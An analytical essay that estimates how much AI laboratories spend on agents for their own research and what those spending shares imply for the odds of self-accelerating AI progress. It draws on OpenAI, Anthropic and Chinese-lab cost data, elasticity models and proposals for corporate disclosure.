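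People still seem to start most of the work. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. Agents working around the clock would use about 14% of their tokens on Sundays. This is good evidence against large numbers of agents running continuously, but weaker evidence against automation, because automated agents can be busiest when people are working. Many of Uber's, for example, review code that engineers have just submitted.

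Other evidence suggests that new technology can raise spending quickly. Jellyfish found that token use per person jumped 648% when the first built-in feature for running several agents arrived in August 2025, and rose by another 25–50% with each later release. Jellyfish had no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. A stronger model does not always have the same effect. Businesses adopted Anthropic's Fable 5 more slowly than expected after its launch, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*.

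## What spending inside AI laboratories shows, and what is not published

AI laboratories run agents on chips they already own or rent, so most of this spending does not appear in payment records such as Ramp's. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July 2026 launch post for a new family of models, contains a rare disclosure about it. The post reports that the share of research compute going to "internal coding inference", which means running coding models for OpenAI's own staff, grew 100-fold in six months.

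### A hundredfold rise from an unknown start

OpenAI published the growth of the share but not its level. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. The table gives some possibilities, assuming that research takes half of the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026.

| Share in January | Share in July | Yearly cost at July's share |
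|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.1% | $25 million |
| 0.01% | 1% | $250 million |
| 0.1% | 10% | $2.5 billion |
| 0.5% | 50% | $12.5 billion |

The announcement is consistent with both the top row, where agents still take a negligible share of the research budget, and the bottom row, where they have already displaced much of OpenAI's experimental work.

Once the share has passed 1%, it cannot grow a hundredfold again. The reported growth implies a doubling about every 27 days. At that pace, a share of 10% in July would have reached 100% by October, so growth had to slow even if agents were becoming more useful every week. A slowdown in this figure is not by itself evidence of diminishing returns.

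OpenAI also reported that its internal use of agentic tokens grew about 22-fold in the same six months. If both figures covered the same work and total research compute stayed constant, each token would have needed about 4.5 times as much compute. Larger models could explain part of the gap. The token count also covers other teams, such as sales and finance, whose use may have grown more slowly. OpenAI may also have used to run some of its researchers' agents on chips it counted as product compute. Moving that work to the research budget would raise the share without any new work.

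OpenAI cautions that these figures do not measure research progress. In the same month, it judged that none of the GPT-5.6 models had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes that threshold as equivalent, relative to 2024, to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI was therefore devoting far more computing to agents while rating their help below that of such an engineer.

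### The rest of the research budget

Final training runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If agents now use more than a tenth, some of that compute must have come from experiments and other exploratory work.

The similar estimates for two Chinese developers depend on several assumptions. Denain and Wu took research compute from the companies' stock-market filings and matched it to models released a quarter later. They estimated the cost of each model's final run from the number of calculations it needed, how fully the chips were used and a price of $1.50–$3 per chip-hour. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run total, and its estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs fall from 22.6% of MiniMax's research compute to 12.2%, close to the figures for OpenAI and Z.ai. Denain and Wu treat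 12.2% as a lower bound because they could not remove the experiments behind those models from the research compute.

Some of the other 80–90% pays for models to generate training data, which is also inference and not an experiment in the usual sense. A laboratory could therefore spend heavily on inference for research without using agents as researchers.

Epoch AI has compared computing costs with payroll at three companies. The percentages below are shares of each company's total expenses.

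| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Compute to serve customers | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2.9 billion, including other costs (30%) | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | Included with staff | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |

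MiniMax spent about three times as much on research compute as on its whole staff, and Z.ai about two and a half times. Even if all staff costs and other expenses were counted as research spending, compute would make up 51% of that spending at MiniMax, 59% at Anthropic and 60% at Z.ai. Epoch AI calls the Anthropic figures somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports of the company's projections and profit margin.

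Laboratories have not been cutting staff to pay for this. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. These staff counts include lawyers and salespeople as well as researchers, and they end before the 2026 surge in coding agents. Hiring could also continue even if agents were automating research. Chan and colleagues point out that people can become more valuable as automation advances, as long as some tasks still need them.

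More recent figures cover total computing only. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the quarter as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin as 11%, which implies adjusted costs of about $15 billion. Computing made up roughly two-thirds of those costs, compared with 70% in 2025, though the two percentages are not strictly comparable because adjusted figures usually leave out some costs. These figures show no sign that computing is crowding out other spending.

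Anthropic expects to buy much more compute. It filed its *Form S-1* (2026) on October 26 to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, or 20 years of spending at the third quarter's rate. He describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that its models would improve their successors. This is good evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe, but the commitments also cover chips for serving customers.

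None of these sources separately reports what a laboratory spends on agents for research. There is no public data series on inference compute as a share of research spending. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues listed the data their model needs and wrote "No data available" beside this item. OpenAI's figure is not a substitute, because it is only a growth rate and excludes salaries.

### What the share would reveal

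If a laboratory that minimises its costs published the share, economists could read it as an elasticity. Such a laboratory moves money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each input produces the same amount of research, m.

A 1% increase in spending on agents then adds m times 1% of the agent budget to research effort. If doubling every input doubles research effort, total research effort equals m times the total budget. Dividing the increase by the total cancels m, so the elasticity of research effort with respect to agent work equals the agents' share of the total budget.

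Cunningham and colleagues extend this to better models. They suppose that the amount of AI labour available for research is

K·C^γ

where K is inference compute, C is capability and γ measures how well quality replaces quantity. A 1% gain in capability is then worth as much as γ% more inference compute. If S_K is the share of research spending that goes to inference, a 1% gain in capability raises research effort by

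γ·S_K percent

Older research on the tradeoff between training and inference implies that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. At those values, one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth 16–35% more inference compute.

Cunningham and colleagues do not combine this formula with their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which requires each index point to raise research effort by about 15%, or more exactly 1/6.5. The following calculation does so and is not theirs:

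γ·S_K > 0.154, so S_K > 0.154/γ

The right-hand column uses the lower threshold, about 0.073, that follows from Anson Ho's estimate of algorithmic progress.

| γ | Inference share needed | Share needed at the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 103%, which is impossible | 49% |
| 0.20 | 77% | 37% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 29% |
| 0.30 | 51% | 24% |

Even with the highest value of γ, inference would have to take about half of the research budget to meet the main threshold. If coding inference took 10% of OpenAI's research compute in July, and computing made up 70% of its research spending, then inference's share of research spending (S_K) would be 7%. Each index point would then raise research effort by only 1–2%. For S_K to reach 51%, inference would need almost three-quarters of research compute, leaving little for experiments and training.

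The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The laboratory minimises its costs and can quickly move money between inputs.
- Doubling every input doubles research effort.
- Better models help research only by making each unit of inference compute do more work.
- The range for γ, which comes from older models, applies to today's research agents.
- The other numbers in the acceleration condition are right, and the economic loop through revenue adds nothing.

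The assumption that laboratories minimise costs looks doubtful when spending is changing fastest. If OpenAI had minimised its costs in both January and July, the elasticity of its research effort with respect to coding inference would have risen roughly 100-fold in six months. It seems more likely that OpenAI was spending too little on agents in January and was catching up. While a laboratory catches up, the share understates how much additional agent work would contribute. The share would overstate this at a laboratory whose staff competed to use tokens, as Meta's did.

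The formula K·C^γ is also open to challenge, because it implies that enough copies of a weak model can always match a strong one. If new models can make discoveries that no number of older models could, γ is too low for that work. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that they calculated their range for γ by dividing estimates from two studies that used different tasks and generations of models. A share below one-half would therefore be evidence against self-sustaining acceleration but would not rule it out.

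### Why a small share can hide a large value

This use of spending shares is consistent with Cunningham's warning that they "will be poor predictors of the value of agentic labor" once we distinguish marginal value from total value.

In an invented example, people's work has an elasticity of 0.8 and agents' work an elasticity of 0.2, and the laboratory adds their outputs together, as Cunningham assumes. At the best level of spending, the laboratory spends $40 million on people and $10 million on agents, and each group's work is worth $50 million. Agents therefore account for a fifth of the spending and half of the value.

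If the laboratory now spends 1% more on each, the extra $100,000 for agents adds about $100,000 of value and the extra $400,000 for people adds about $400,000, the same one-to-four ratio as the spending. The agents' share of spending therefore correctly measures the effect of the next improvement in agents, which the acceleration condition depends on, but it badly understates what the laboratory would lose without them.

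The total value of research can't be divided into separate shares for people and agents if they multiply each other's work. Suppose research effort equals people's work to the power of 0.8 times agents' work to the power of 0.2. The laboratory again spends a fifth of its budget on agents, and doubling their work raises research effort by 15%. Removing nine-tenths of their work lowers it by 37%, compared with about 18% in the additive example. Research stops completely if either group's work is removed entirely.

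Real research probably mixes the two. An agent that finds a faster way to run a model adds value even without a researcher's supervision, whereas an agent that codes a researcher's idea is worth more if the idea is good. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, working on its own, made OpenAI's computing more efficient in several ways. If one such change cost $10,000 in tokens and cut an annual computing bill of $10 billion by 0.1%, it would save $10 million a year while adding very little to spending on tokens.

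Counts of output do not measure its value. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The increase may reflect faster research or longer programs that achieve the same result.

### How the share moves as agents get cheaper

Tracking the share of research spending that goes to agents over time would be more useful than a single figure, because how the share changes with the price of agent work would show how easily agents replace other inputs. The table starts with a laboratory that spends 10% of its research budget on agents, then assumes that the price of agent work falls tenfold while the total budget and other prices stay the same. The results come from the standard economic formula for substitution, and the starting numbers are invented.

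| How easily agents replace other inputs | Agents' share afterwards | Research from the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity of substitution 0.5) | 3% | 15% more |
| Moderately (1) | 10% | 26% more |
| Easily (2) | 53% | 90% more |

Research increases in every row, even where the agents' share falls by two-thirds. Agents could therefore be useful even if their share fell, but a falling share would suggest that something else, such as experiments, was limiting research. The bottom row is closer to what an explosion requires, because the laboratory keeps finding ways to use agents in place of people and experiments.

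OpenAI's hundredfold rise resembles the bottom row, but its models also became more capable during those six months. Some of the increase was probably work that the models could not have done in January at any price. To tell these causes apart, an outsider would need the share, the price of agent work and a measure of the models' capabilities, all for the same dates.

### What laboratories could disclose

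Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures of how far companies have automated AI research and the effects of that automation. One is the capital share, the percentage of research spending that goes to compute. They think companies could calculate it easily, because companies already track research costs for budgets and taxes.

The capital share alone cannot show whether spending on agents is rising, because it also includes spending on experiments and training. The laboratory in the earlier example spends $30 million on salaries, $60 million on experiments and final training, and $10 million on agents, so its capital share is 70%. Spending another $10 million on either agents or experiments would raise it to 73%. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that larger training runs, changing chip prices or waste can also raise the share. They suggest combining it with a breakdown of computing by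 use, including internal inference. Comparing internal inference with the computing used to serve customers would help to distinguish automation from the company's general growth.

Cunningham and colleagues ask for spending on each input over time. They also want separate figures for researchers and engineers, because total headcount does not distinguish between them.

Dollar figures would still need adjusting for prices. Growth in research spending is the sum of growth in input prices and growth in input quantities. Suppose in the same laboratory wages rise 10%, the cost of computing for experiments and training falls 25%, and the price of agent work halves. If total spending stays flat, the laboratory gets about 24% more inputs. No standard price index fits AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories build their own.

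Such an index would have to track the efficiency of agents as well as the price of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A laboratory that kept agents' share of its compute constant would therefore have got about 77% more agent work from each unit of compute. If the index also counted better models as cheaper labour, analysts would have to avoid counting the same improvement again through γ.

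The strongest evidence would come from an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, then comparing their progress. Because this is expensive, they also suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be for laboratories to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

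Doubling one input may be too small a change to show whether the inputs are complements or substitutes. In the earlier comparison, twice the agent work made research 1.33 times as fast with complements and 1.46 times as fast with substitutes, a difference few managers could reliably guess. With ten times the agent work, the speeds were 1.82 and 4.33, which an experiment could distinguish much more easily. A laboratory could give some teams ten times the usual token budget while keeping their chips for experiments fixed.

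| Evidence | Pattern that favours explosion | Pattern that favours levelling off |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share | It keeps rising, mainly because of internal inference | It settles, or rises only because of training and experiments |
| Agents' share of research spending | It rises well beyond 10% as agent work gets cheaper | It stops rising or falls as agent work gets cheaper |
| Spending adjusted for prices | Algorithmic efficiency speeds up while total inputs grow steadily | Agent work multiplies but efficiency grows no faster |
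| Random agent budgets | Teams with ten times the agents progress several times as fast | Those teams progress less than twice as fast |

No single measure would be decisive. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate almost all of its research and still progress slowly because one task needed people. Automating that task might then greatly speed up progress while barely changing the measures. Most of the measures also lag behind events, so progress could start to accelerate before it appeared in them.

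### Secrecy and bookkeeping

Laboratories have commercial reasons not to publish details of their spending. Chan and colleagues rate a breakdown of computing as highly sensitive, because competitors could learn from it how much computing a company has and how productively it does research. In 2024, many leading companies stopped disclosing the compute used for pre-training, the main stage of training. The capital share is less sensitive because it reveals little about methods.

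Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, possibly for publication as industry totals. Totals would protect secrets poorly because there are only a few leading laboratories, and each could subtract its own figures. Totals could also hide runaway growth at one company if the others grew more slowly. A laboratory could instead disclose a range, such as 1–5% or 20–50% of research spending. Competitors would learn little from the range, but outsiders would learn far more than from a reported hundredfold increase with no starting figure.

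Outsiders would also have to trust the figures. Chan and colleagues point out that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company raising money on the promise of automated research has a reason to overstate it. Independent auditors could check the totals, but only if companies agreed on what to count.

One source of disagreement is how to price a laboratory's own agents. A laboratory pays for chips and electricity, not the list price it charges customers. At the 40% gross margin used in Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic, agent work with a list price of $10 million would cost the company $6 million to provide. But if chips are scarce and customers are waiting, running those agents means giving up $10 million of sales, so the higher figure better reflects their cost.

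A larger problem is that a laboratory's accounts might list the experiments agents order under experimental compute. In METR's tests, these experiments made up most of the cost of agents' research. Suppose agents order $40 million of the example laboratory's $50 million of experiments. Its spending on agents is 10% of the research budget if accountants count only inference, and 50% if they include those experiments. The formula γ·S_K should use the 10% figure, because the laboratory buys inference and experiments separately and a shortage of either can limit what the other achieves. The 50% figure better describes how much of the budget agents control.
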